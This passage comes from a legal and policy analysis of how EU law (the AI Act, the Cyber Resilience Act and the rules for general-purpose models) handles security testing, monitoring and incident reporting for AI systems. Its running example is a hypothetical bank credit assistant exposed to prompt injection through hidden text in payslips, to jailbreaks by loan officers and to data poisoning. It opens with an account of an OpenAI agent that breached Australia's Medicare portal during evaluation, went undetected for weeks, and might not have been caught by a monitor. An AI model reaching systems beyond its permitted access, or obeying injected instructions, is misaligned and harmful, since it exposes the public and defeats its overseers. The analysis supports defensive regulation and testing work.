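| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

The government made the breach public soon afterwards. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September. It later told an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

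A pre-launch test of a finished product would have come too late, because OpenAI was still training and evaluating its models. Testing the public version would also have revealed little about an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards. It would have been more useful to check, before the run began, which outside websites the agent could reach from the test environment and what it could do there.

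Attack testing of the portal itself earlier in the year might have found the weakness before the agent did. The weakness was in a government server, and a human attacker could have used it too. Penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, helped Services Australia confirm it within five days of the email.

Monitoring could have made the most difference. OpenAI discovered the breach from its records in August, while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It began that review only after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. A monitor reading the same records during the run could have raised an alarm on the first day, and one with the power to block actions might have stopped the breach. However, AISI's sandbox results suggest that a monitor might not have noticed the breach.

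A reporting duty would not have prevented the breach. If the deadline ran from discovery, the duty would have changed nothing during the first 54 days. After that, it could have helped a great deal. A 72-hour deadline, for example, would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, 26 days before it sent the email. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner, so the duty would have to allow an incomplete first report.

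The report would also have to go to somebody who reads it promptly. OpenAI's email sat in the inbox for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

The delay mattered even though the agent apparently took no personal data. The weakness was still there when Services Australia checked in September, so for almost three months anyone else who found it could have used it.

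## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. Its most detailed duties apply to high-risk uses such as the credit assistant's. The assistant is high-risk even if it only prepares a decision that a loan officer then makes. Article 6(3) exempts some preparatory tools, but never one that profiles people, and assessing an applicant's finances by computer is profiling.

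The Act clearly requires high-risk systems to be tested before launch, monitored afterwards and reassessed after some changes. Its rules for these systems do not mention attack testing after launch. Any duty to keep testing the credit assistant with attacks would have to come from more general wording, especially Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to maintain cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle".

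### New dates, and a gap for older systems

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Under the new Article 113, they apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes lending, hiring and education;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety check under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.

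The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and officially published, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The vendor has only a draft standard for cybersecurity.

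The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to the copy of Article 113 in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Articles 72 (monitoring) and 73 (incident reports) are in a different chapter, and Article 43(4) (reassessment after changes) is in Section 5, so all three seem to have applied since 2 August 2026. They probably have no effect yet, because they concern only high-risk systems and the article that defines those systems has been postponed.

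Some older systems may never come under the Act. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Under recital 39, having one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the vendor lawfully supplies the credit assistant to one bank before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling it to other banks without any certification, as long as the design stays the same. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030.

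This is a poor rule for security. A newly published attack does not change a system's design, so an old credit assistant could become insecure without ever coming under Article 15. The rule also gives the vendor a reason to leave a weak guardrail unfixed, since a significant redesign would trigger all the duties at once. It is also unclear what counts as significant. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, but that test depends on what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment, and an old system has never had one.

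From here on, suppose that the vendor first launches the credit assistant in January 2028, so that the duties apply in full.

### Testing before launch

Article 9(8) requires the provider to test a high-risk system during development, as appropriate, and "in any event, prior to" launch. The provider must choose its measures and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, and the Act sets no number for them. For example, the vendor might decide that no more than 2% of documents with hidden instructions may change the assistant's recommendation. Using the 95% interval from the earlier refund example, it would need to see 183 independent attacks fail in a row to be confident of meeting that limit.

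Article 15(5) lists attacks that security measures must address where appropriate, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The list does not name prompt injection, but the same paragraph requires systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. This clearly covers an applicant who hides an instruction in a payslip. It fits a loan officer who jailbreaks the assistant less well, because the bank has authorised the officer to use it, but the jailbreak could still count as an input designed to make the model err.

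These rules do not require testers to adapt their attacks to the defence. A vendor could meet the threshold it set for itself by testing against a fixed list of old attacks, a method that Nasr and colleagues showed to be weak.

The vendor also judges the results itself. For most Annex III systems, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, in which the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and design process. The provider then signs a declaration that the system conforms and adds the CE mark. According to Recital 43 of the European Union's amending law, the only Annex III systems that currently involve outside assessors are biometric ones, such as remote face recognition. National authorities can later demand the vendor's documents and investigate, but the assistant might be in use for years before they do.

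Under internal control, the company picks the attacks, sets the pass mark and decides whether its product has passed, and it cannot sell the product if it fails. An outside assessor could at least object to an easy test, although an outsider's certificate would go out of date just as fast as the vendor's.

### Whether Article 15 implies repeated attack testing

Article 15(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of cybersecurity and perform consistently in this respect "throughout their lifecycle". This can be read as a lasting duty of result, under which the provider is responsible if the system doesn't stay secure. The provider would then have to repeat its attack tests, since nobody can know whether a system is still secure without attacking it. On the other reading, the Act requires tests once, before launch, and only data collection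 afterwards.

Several provisions can support either reading, depending on which words one stresses.

| Provision | For repeated attack testing | For testing once |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1): consistent cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle" | The duty lasts as long as the system is in use | The duty is to "design and develop" the system well, which happens before launch |
| Article 9(2): risk management as a "continuous iterative process" | A new attack is a new risk, and assessing it takes a test | Point (c) tells providers to assess further risks from monitoring data |
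| Article 17(1)(d): written test procedures for before, during and after development, and their frequency | Only tests that recur have a frequency | The provider chooses the frequency, and "after development" can still be before launch |
| Article 72(2): data that let the provider evaluate "continuous compliance" | Compliance includes Article 15, and logs cannot show whether untried attacks would work | The duty is to collect and analyse data, not to create it by attacking the system |

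The Act's definitions favour the narrower reading. The Act defines a post-market monitoring system as activities to collect and review "experience gained from the use" of AI systems (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). A staged attack in the vendor's laboratory is not experience from use. The definition of testing data likewise refers to confirming a system's performance before launch. Article 55 explicitly requires attack testing for the most capable general-purpose models, which suggests that the legislators would have stated the same requirement for high-risk systems if they had intended it.

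Article 72(2) supports the wider reading on one point. If the provider can evaluate its compliance with Article 15 only by attacking the system, then a monitoring plan without any attacks cannot do what Article 72(2) requires. Article 72(2) also lets the provider collect data from "other sources" besides its customers, which could include the provider's own tests.

On balance, the narrower reading fits the wording on testing better. Under that reading, the vendor is still responsible if the credit assistant becomes insecure, because a system can stop meeting Article 15 even if the vendor has run every required test. Article 20 then requires a provider with "reason to consider" that its system does not conform to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell its customers.

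If the newly published attack in Event B succeeds 40% of the time, and the vendor's own limit was 2%, the publication gives the vendor reason to consider that the assistant no longer conforms. The only practical way to find out is to try the attack. Not having read the research would be a weak defence, because Article 9(2) requires the vendor to review risks regularly and "reason to consider" does not depend on what the vendor noticed.

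So the Act implies something close to a duty to retest when a new threat emerges, at least for well-known attacks that clearly concern the product. It doesn't clearly require anyone to look for unpublished attacks. Even the duty to retest is uncertain, because Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of security, and a vendor could argue that its system's security remains appropriate if an attack is rare or expensive. No court could have settled this yet, because Article 15 is not yet in force.

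### Monitoring, logs and repairs

Article 72 requires the vendor to monitor the credit assistant for as long as it is in use. The vendor must gather and analyse data "actively and systematically", so waiting for complaints is not enough. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the vendor must include a written monitoring plan in the technical documentation.

The 2026 amendments made it less certain what this plan must contain. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. Under the new Article 72(3), the Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. According to recital 41 of the amendments, the template is voluntary and the change lets providers tailor monitoring to their organisation.

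Some flexibility is useful, because an exam-marking program and a credit assistant need different monitoring. But a binding template would have been the simplest place to settle the argument about Article 15. The Commission could have used it to require each provider to state how often it attacks its own system and with what methods. The Commission can still request this information in the guidance, but providers may then leave it out.

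Monitoring depends on logs. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, including events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer.

For most systems, the Act does not list the events to record. A log for the credit assistant might show that it opened a payslip at 10:42 and recommended approval at 10:43. An investigator could not find a prompt injection from that log, because they would need the hidden text or at least a copy of the document. But keeping every payslip in the log would expose customers' data to any attacker who gained access to it.

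Six months may also be too short. It would have covered OpenAI's delay in discovering the Medicare breach, but an applicant's hidden instruction might not be found until the loan fails, perhaps two years later.

The bank will hold much of the evidence. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions and pass on relevant information. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, which may not cover hidden instructions in documents. The vendor therefore needs to tell the bank what to look for, such as recommendations that don't match the figures on the payslip.

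The vendor also depends on the company that hosts the model. The amended Article 25(4) requires the two companies to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. The text now names suppliers of AI models, and breaches of this duty can now lead to a fine. The vendor could use the duty to ask for advance notice of model updates and permission to run attack tests on the hosted model. But the article lists neither, so a small vendor may have to bargain for them with a much larger company.

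Under Article 20, the vendor must repair the assistant if monitoring reveals a weakness. Every repair also changes the system, so the vendor may have to assess it again.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. As Osborne Clarke's copy of Article 3(23) sets out, a change is substantial if it meets three conditions:

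1. It happens after launch.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, which include cybersecurity, or it modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Event B meets none of these conditions, so it never leads to a new conformity assessment, however dangerous the attack is.

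Event A, an update to the hosted model, is much harder. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a recruitment tool whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, significantly changing the accuracy of the tool's predictions. CERRE's answer depends on whether the first conformity assessment anticipated the update.

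There is a good case for counting such an update, because the model performs most of the credit assistant's functions and the old attack tests were run on a different model. But companies update models often, and a full reassessment every time would be slow and expensive. Requiring one could also lead a vendor to keep an old model with known weaknesses.

The third condition is partly circular. The vendor must reassess the assistant if the update affects its cybersecurity, but the vendor cannot know whether it does without testing the new version. A vendor that skips the test can say that it knows of no effect. The rule would work better if any replacement of the model required a short set of attack tests, and the need for a full assessment depended on the results.

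CERRE suggests that the forthcoming guidelines use criteria such as new functions that bring new or greater risks, and changes that "significantly" affect performance, bias or robustness. The Act's definition doesn't include the word "significantly" and depends only on whether the change affects compliance, so this proposal would exempt more updates than the Act's text does. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in the outcome, supported or contributed to the series of papers, though CERRE attributes the views to the author alone.

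CERRE's list of changes that can alter a system's risks includes security repairs, such as replacing guardrails and reconfiguring filters, as well as new tools, new data sources and revised system prompts. But Vassilev advises updating guardrails constantly. If each update required a new conformity assessment, vendors who followed that advice would face a heavier regulatory burden.

The Commission's Blue Guide to product law reduces the problem somewhat. It allows companies to treat software updates that do not affect compliance as maintenance. CERRE notes that even after a substantial modification, the Guide does not require a company to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. If the vendor tightened the filter on outgoing emails, for instance, it would not have to retest whether the assistant discriminates against older applicants.

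#### Changes planned in advance

Under the second condition, a change that the provider foresaw or planned in the first conformity assessment is not a substantial modification. Article 43(4) explicitly applies this rule to systems that continue to learn after launch, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

The credit assistant's vendor might write a careful plan for moving to newer versions of the same developer's model. Before each move, it would run 400 prompt injections and every attack that has ever succeeded against the assistant. It would switch only if the new version did at least as well as the old one, and it would switch back if results got worse in use. With this plan, the vendor would avoid a new conformity assessment but would test more often than the Act otherwise requires.

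CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, since a broad definition means fewer reassessments later. A careless plan might mention only "future improvements to the model". A sensible authority would reject such a plan, because nobody can assess an unspecified change. But the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider needs to approve the plan in advance. In the US, the regulator reviews similar plans for medical devices.

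Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. In CERRE's hospital example, one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how closely to watch the patient afterwards. The first program's provider recalibrates it, as planned, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the second program may miss patients who are getting worse, even though it hasn't changed. Neither program has clearly undergone a substantial modification. The same could happen if the bank passed the credit assistant's summaries to a separate fraud detector.

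#### Changes by the bank or the model's developer

Event C, the new brokers' mailbox, gives attackers another way in, so it could well affect compliance with Article 15. If the vendor documented mailboxes as a supported option and had tested one, the change was foreseeable and the bank remains a deployer. If the bank's own programmers built the connection, the change may be a substantial modification.

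In that case, Article 25(1) makes the bank the provider of the modified system. The bank must then carry out a conformity assessment and take on the monitoring and reporting duties. Under the amended Article 25(2), the vendor stops being the provider of that system but must give the bank technical documentation, information about known weaknesses and targeted access for testing. A bank that makes a change as small as adding one mailbox may not realise that it has taken on these duties.

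Article 25(1) also covers any "other third-party" that makes a substantial modification. Under a literal reading, the model's developer could become the provider of the credit assistant by updating the hosted model. That would be strange, because the developer may not even know the assistant exists, and would have to reassess it without having seen the bank's documents or lending policy. It would be more sensible to leave the duty with the vendor and use the agreement under Article 25(4) to require the developer to give notice of updates.

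The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification. They do not appear to have come out as of early December 2026, so vendors still have to guess whether a model update or a new tool counts as one.

### Incident reports

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to a national authority, but a successful attack is not automatically a serious incident. According to Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious only if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

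- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. It is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

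The leak of customer records in Event D would probably qualify, because the EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form in September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act* consultation notice, 2025). A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that financial companies already have to report major computer incidents under a separate law. Under the draft, they would have to file an additional AI Act report only for incidents that involve fundamental rights, such as privacy violations or discriminatory loan approvals. The Commission does not seem to have published a final version yet.

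Other successful attacks would go unreported. Suppose an applicant's hidden instruction makes the assistant recommend a loan, but the loan officer notices that the figures are inconsistent and refuses the loan. The attack got past every technical guardrail but caused none of the listed harms, so Article 73 does not apply. If the officer approves the loan and the bank loses €20,000, the loss might count as harm to property, but probably not as serious harm.

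The vendor would also have no serious incident to report if a researcher found a flaw like EchoLeak in the credit assistant before any attacker used it. Article 20(2) partly fills this gap. A provider that learns that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities, even if nobody has suffered harm. However, the article sets no deadline in days, and the vendor makes the initial decision about whether a weakness is dangerous enough to trigger these duties.

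The rules also would not have covered the Medicare breach, even if it had happened in the EU. Article 2(8) generally excludes training and evaluation before launch, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agent also seems to have caused none of the listed harms, since it apparently took no personal data.

A report can prevent attacks on other companies only if the information reaches them in time. Article 73 requires the affected provider to report to the authorities, investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it does not require anyone to describe the attack to other vendors. Attacks on one model often work on others, so a competitor with a similar loan tool may have the same weakness. The competitor would have no reason to test for it without a warning from an authority or the first vendor.

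## The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, explicitly requires security testing after launch, whereas the AI Act leaves room for argument. Under the CRA, manufacturers must apply "effective and regular tests and reviews" to the security of their products for as long as they support them. The law covers most connected hardware and software, from baby monitors to operating systems, and the testing duty begins on 11 December 2027.

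The CRA's main limitation for AI is that it regulates products and leaves most online services to other laws. It would cover the credit assistant if the bank installed it as a program, but probably not if loan officers used it through a website, even though the same hidden instruction could work on both versions.

### What counts as a product

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that a company supplies commercially in the EU and that users can be expected to connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. A free app can count, for instance if the supplier makes money from its users' data. Medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment are exempt because they have their own security rules. Open-source software is generally exempt if its developers do not make money from it.

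A product also includes any "remote data processing" it needs. Processing on a distant server counts if it meets two conditions:

- the manufacturer developed the software that does the processing, or was responsible for its development;
- the product could not perform one of its functions without it.

If a smart door lock comes with an online service that lets the owner open the door from work, the Act treats that service as part of the lock, but it does not cover a website that only advertises the lock.

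### The support period

The manufacturer must choose a support period that reflects how long people will probably use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see when support ends.

Throughout this period, Part II of Annex I requires the manufacturer to:

- document the product's vulnerabilities and list at least its main software components;
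- fix vulnerabilities "without delay", in relation to the risk they pose;
- test and review the product's security regularly;
- have a contact address and a policy for people who report weaknesses;
- publish a description of each vulnerability after releasing an update that fixes it.

Publishing the description helps with a problem the AI Act leaves open, because a competitor with a similar product can read it and check for the same weakness. In justified cases, the manufacturer may postpone publication until users have had a chance to install the update.

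Five years is a long time to support an AI product. If the company hosting the credit assistant's model retires that model after 18 months, the vendor must find another model and keep handling the product's vulnerabilities.

The CRA also treats repairs more sensibly than the AI Act, under which a vendor that replaces a guardrail may have to work out whether it has substantially modified the system. Under Recital 39 of the CRA, a security update meant to reduce risk is not a substantial modification if the product's purpose stays the same. The European Commission published guidance on the CRA in July 2026, and an industry coalition welcomed it partly because it makes routine security fixes less likely to trigger "disproportionate compliance burdens", according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. But a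 high-risk AI system must also comply with the AI Act, so its vendor still has to work out whether a fix counts as a substantial modification under that Act.

An update that adds a new feature, by contrast, can be a substantial modification. Recital 39 gives the example of adding a new way to put data into an application, which gives attackers another way in. If the vendor adds the brokers' mailbox in an update and didn't plan for it in the original risk assessment, the vendor would probably have to check the product's compliance again.

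### How often is "regular"?

The CRA sets no interval between security tests. The manufacturer decides first, because it must write a risk assessment that explains how it will handle vulnerabilities, and must update the assessment during the support period. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can ask for the documentation and disagree with it. Breaking the rules in Annex I can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €600 million, up to 2.5% of that turnover.

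An authority that wants to object to a manufacturer's testing schedule can rely on the requirement that tests be "effective". If a manufacturer tests once a year and a new attack appears at a random time, attackers have on average six months to use it before the next test. With monthly tests, they have about two weeks. Yearly testing may be enough for a smart light bulb, but it is hard to call it effective for the credit assistant, whose model may change several times a year.

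The Act is less clear about whether the tests must include attacks. A manufacturer could test and review a product's security without attacking it, for example by scanning its code for known flaws, comparing its list of components with a public database of vulnerabilities, and reviewing who has access to what. Annex I does not mention attack testing, whereas the EU's rules for banks name penetration tests.

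For ordinary software, a programme of scans and reviews might therefore comply. The argument is much weaker for a product built on a language model. The weakness that makes the credit assistant follow instructions in a payslip isn't in any line of code, so a code scanner can't find it. Testers have to try such payslips and adapt their attacks to the product's defences, because Nasr and colleagues showed that a fixed list of old attacks reveals little. The best reading is that an "effective" test of such a product has to include attack testing, but a vendor could dispute this until a standard, an authority or a court settles it.

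The Act requires manufacturers to test regularly but does not say how often. Other provisions come close to requiring a retest when a new threat appears. The manufacturer must record relevant information from third parties and, where applicable, update its risk assessment. If it has "reason to believe" that the product no longer meets the requirements, it must take corrective measures immediately. In Event B, where researchers publish an attack that plausibly works on the credit assistant, the vendor could not safely wait for its next scheduled test.

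### Reporting since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through a single online platform. These reporting duties began 15 months before most of the Act's other duties, and they also apply to products that were already on sale (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its security decisions.

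| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

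The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. Small companies must meet the 24-hour deadline too, but authorities cannot fine them for missing it.

A vulnerability is *actively exploited* if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Recital 68 excludes vulnerabilities that people find through good-faith testing. A flaw like EchoLeak, which a security firm found and which apparently affected no customers, would not require a report, although anyone could report it voluntarily.

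The definition of a *severe incident* in Article 14 includes incidents that could damage a product's ability to protect important data or functions. Recital 68 describes a narrower category of attacks on the manufacturer's development, production or maintenance, such as a hacker inserting malicious code into an update. Poisoning the data used to train the vendor's loan model would fit even this narrower description.

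These reporting deadlines are much shorter than the AI Act's, which normally allow 15 days and apply only after serious harm. But until 11 December 2027, a manufacturer has to report an exploited vulnerability without having any duty under the CRA to fix it. That will remain true for products sold before that date unless someone substantially modifies them later. The final report is due only after a fix or other protective measure becomes available, so if the manufacturer never produces one, the deadline never arrives. Product liability law may still give the manufacturer a reason to act, because it can make the manufacturer pay for damage that a missing security update causes.

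### Are jailbreaks and prompt injections vulnerabilities?

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. For "cyber threat", it relies on the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, whose definition covers any event or action that could harm computer systems, their users or other people. Under these definitions, a vulnerability does not have to involve a programming error.

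Recital 51 of the CRA makes it difficult to argue that the word "vulnerability" excludes prompt injection. Under the recital, makers of high-risk AI systems should consider "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks" and assess attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's behaviour. An applicant who hides instructions in a payslip is making such an attempt. A product can be susceptible to an attack without being defective, so prompt injection can be a vulnerability even if a model that follows instructions in its input is working as designed. Recitals help to interpret a law but do not create duties, and this one concerns only high-risk systems.

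Jailbreaks are harder, because the attacker is often an authorised user and the result may be nothing worse than offensive text. The CRA defines cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident, so the answer should depend on what the jailbreak can achieve. Applied to an installed credit assistant, the definitions suggest these answers:

| What happens | Is the weakness a vulnerability? | Must the vendor report it? |
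|---|---|---|
| An applicant's payslip makes the assistant send out other customers' records | Yes | Yes |
| An applicant's payslip makes it recommend a bad loan | Probably, because an outsider has manipulated one of its main functions | Probably |
| A loan officer uses a jailbreak to read a neighbour's file | Probably, because the jailbreak defeats the limits on access | Yes, if the officer counts as a malicious actor |
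| A loan officer uses a jailbreak to get an offensive poem | Probably not | No |
| A researcher shows the vendor a payslip that works | Yes | No |

If prompt injection counts as a vulnerability, Annex I, read strictly, could ban any AI assistant that reads documents from strangers. It requires manufacturers to supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", but nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, and every model in the contest that Zou and colleagues studied failed repeatedly.

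The CRA offers two ways around this. First, a vulnerability is *exploitable* only if an attacker could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". If the vendor's software blocks every email to an address outside the bank, an attacker cannot use a hidden instruction to email records out, even if the model follows it. This interpretation would encourage vendors to build guardrails outside the model.

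The second way is through recital 55, which applies when a requirement is incompatible with the nature of a product. The manufacturer can then explain why in its documentation and deal with the risk by other means, such as warning users or limiting the product to trusted environments. That would be a poor solution for the credit assistant, because a bank cannot treat applicants' payslips as trusted and a warning does not help a loan officer notice white text on a white page.

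### Installed software and hosted services

Companies argued for years about how far the CRA applies to online services. *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, called this a "long-debated" question that the Commission urgently needed to answer. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) said the law's "tricky nuances" include the line between a digital product and software as a service, which customers use over the internet.

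The Commission's guidance distinguishes software products from the "mere remote provision of services", according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to consult it when interpreting the law. The industry coalition thinks the final version makes the scope clearer. But many of the law's terms are open to interpretation and still raise questions in practice, according to Noerr's *EU Commission sets out details of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

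The CRA probably does not cover purely hosted services. Its definition covers a product "and its remote data processing solutions", so the remote part must belong to a product. A different law, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, also already applies to cloud services, including software as a service (Recital 12). The weaker argument for including hosted services is that the CRA covers software that a company supplies for "use", and a web page usually runs some code on the user's own computer.

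The credit assistant could fall on either side of this line, depending on how the vendor supplies it.

When a vendor supplies a program that contains a downloadable model, and a bank installs both on its own servers, the CRA covers the whole product. The vendor has to test it regularly and handle its vulnerabilities, including those in the model.

The program installed at the bank sends text to the vendor's server, which passes it to another company's hosted model. The CRA covers the program and the vendor's server. It probably doesn't cover the model, because recital 12 excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. It might cover the model if the vendor had paid the other company to develop one specially for it.

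The hosted model, which is the part most open to manipulation, could therefore fall outside what the CRA counts as the product. If so, replacing the model with a new version (Event A) does not change the product under the CRA, even though all the product's answers may have changed. The AI Act has a better starting point because it applies to the AI system as a whole. But the CRA still requires the installed program to be secure enough for the risks it faces, and one of those risks is that the model sends back a harmful request. To test for that, the vendor has to attack the complete assistant with the hosted model connected.

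If the bank uses the AI system only through a browser, the CRA probably doesn't apply. Directive 2022/2555 would apply to a medium-sized or large cloud provider, but it covers how an organisation manages its security risks and doesn't set requirements for each product. A small vendor would generally be outside that law too.

The duty to test should cover hosted software, because an attacker can hide instructions in a payslip just as easily when the assistant runs in a browser. Otherwise, a vendor could avoid the duty by turning its installed program into a website. Hosting might justify different rules for updates, since a vendor can repair hosted software for every customer at once, as Microsoft could with Copilot.

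### The link to the AI Act

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, also added a new Article 42(3) to that Act. If a high-risk system falls within the CRA's scope and meets the conditions of the CRA's Article 12(1), the law treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The conditions are:

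1. The product meets the security requirements in Part I of Annex I to the CRA.
2. The manufacturer's processes meet the vulnerability-handling requirements in Part II, which include regular testing.
3. The EU declaration of conformity issued under the CRA demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Article 42(3) has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. It will have little effect before December 2027. The AI Act's duties for systems like the credit assistant begin on 2 December 2027, and the CRA's main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Article 42(3) covers only cybersecurity, so the vendor must still meet Article 15's requirements for accuracy and robustness.

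Under the third condition, a vendor counts as meeting Article 15 only if it demonstrates the protection that the article requires, including protection against poisoned data and manipulated inputs. At least on paper, this prevents vendors from following general security rules while ignoring attacks specific to AI. The rule saves vendors some duplicate paperwork but should not lower the standard.

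The CRA's general requirements would not be enough without that condition. They fit some AI attacks well. For example, a product that leaks customer records through prompt injection violates the requirement to protect confidential data. They fit data poisoning less well, because the attack may happen before the product exists. The list of components doesn't help much either, because the CRA defines a component as software or hardware. A training set of past loan decisions is neither, so it might never appear on the list, even if it was poisoned.

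The CRA's approach to repairs also suits ordinary software better than AI models. Manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. A programmer can often correct one faulty line without changing the rest of a program, but retraining a model to resist hidden instructions may also change which loans it recommends, so the vendor would have to test much more than the repair.

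AI products that are not high-risk have less specific protection. An assistant that summarises people's private email is vulnerable to the same prompt injections as the credit assistant. If users install it, the CRA's general rules apply, but recital 51 and the third condition do not. Orrick reports that the Commission may publish more guidance for manufacturers subject to both the CRA and other EU product laws, which could help at least those with high-risk systems.

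The third condition also provides only as much assurance as the evidence behind the declaration. The manufacturer issues the declaration on its own responsibility, and the CRA requires it to include details such as the product's name and the standards used, but not test results. Test results go in the technical documentation, which authorities can request. The credit assistant falls under the AI Act's internal control procedure, so nobody outside the company has to examine the tests before launch. By contrast, some high-risk AI systems that are also security products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment of their cybersecurity.

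Authorities can check products later. The CRA requires them to run coordinated inspections, called sweeps, of particular types of product, and allows them to buy products under a cover identity. If they chose loan software for a sweep and hid instructions in the payslips, they might be the first people outside the vendor to test the credit assistant by attacking it.

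## The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models

The credit assistant depends on another company's hosted model, which the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover. The AI Act has separate rules for the developers of such models. If the model is among the most capable, Article 55 explicitly requires its developer to test it with attacks. The Act doesn't explicitly require this for high-risk systems such as the credit assistant.

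Article 55 does not set a time or frequency for this testing. A voluntary code of practice provides much of the missing detail, and companies that sign it promise to reassess their models after major changes and when new attacks undermine earlier results. But these rules are about large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so a developer could follow all of them without testing whether its model obeys instructions hidden in a document such as a payslip.

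### Which models have "systemic risk"

In the AI Act, a *systemic risk* is a danger specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through products that use those models. A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, according to *Article 51* in the European Commission's online copy of the amended law.

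The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A computer that performs a billion billion of these operations a second would need about 116 days to reach that number. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

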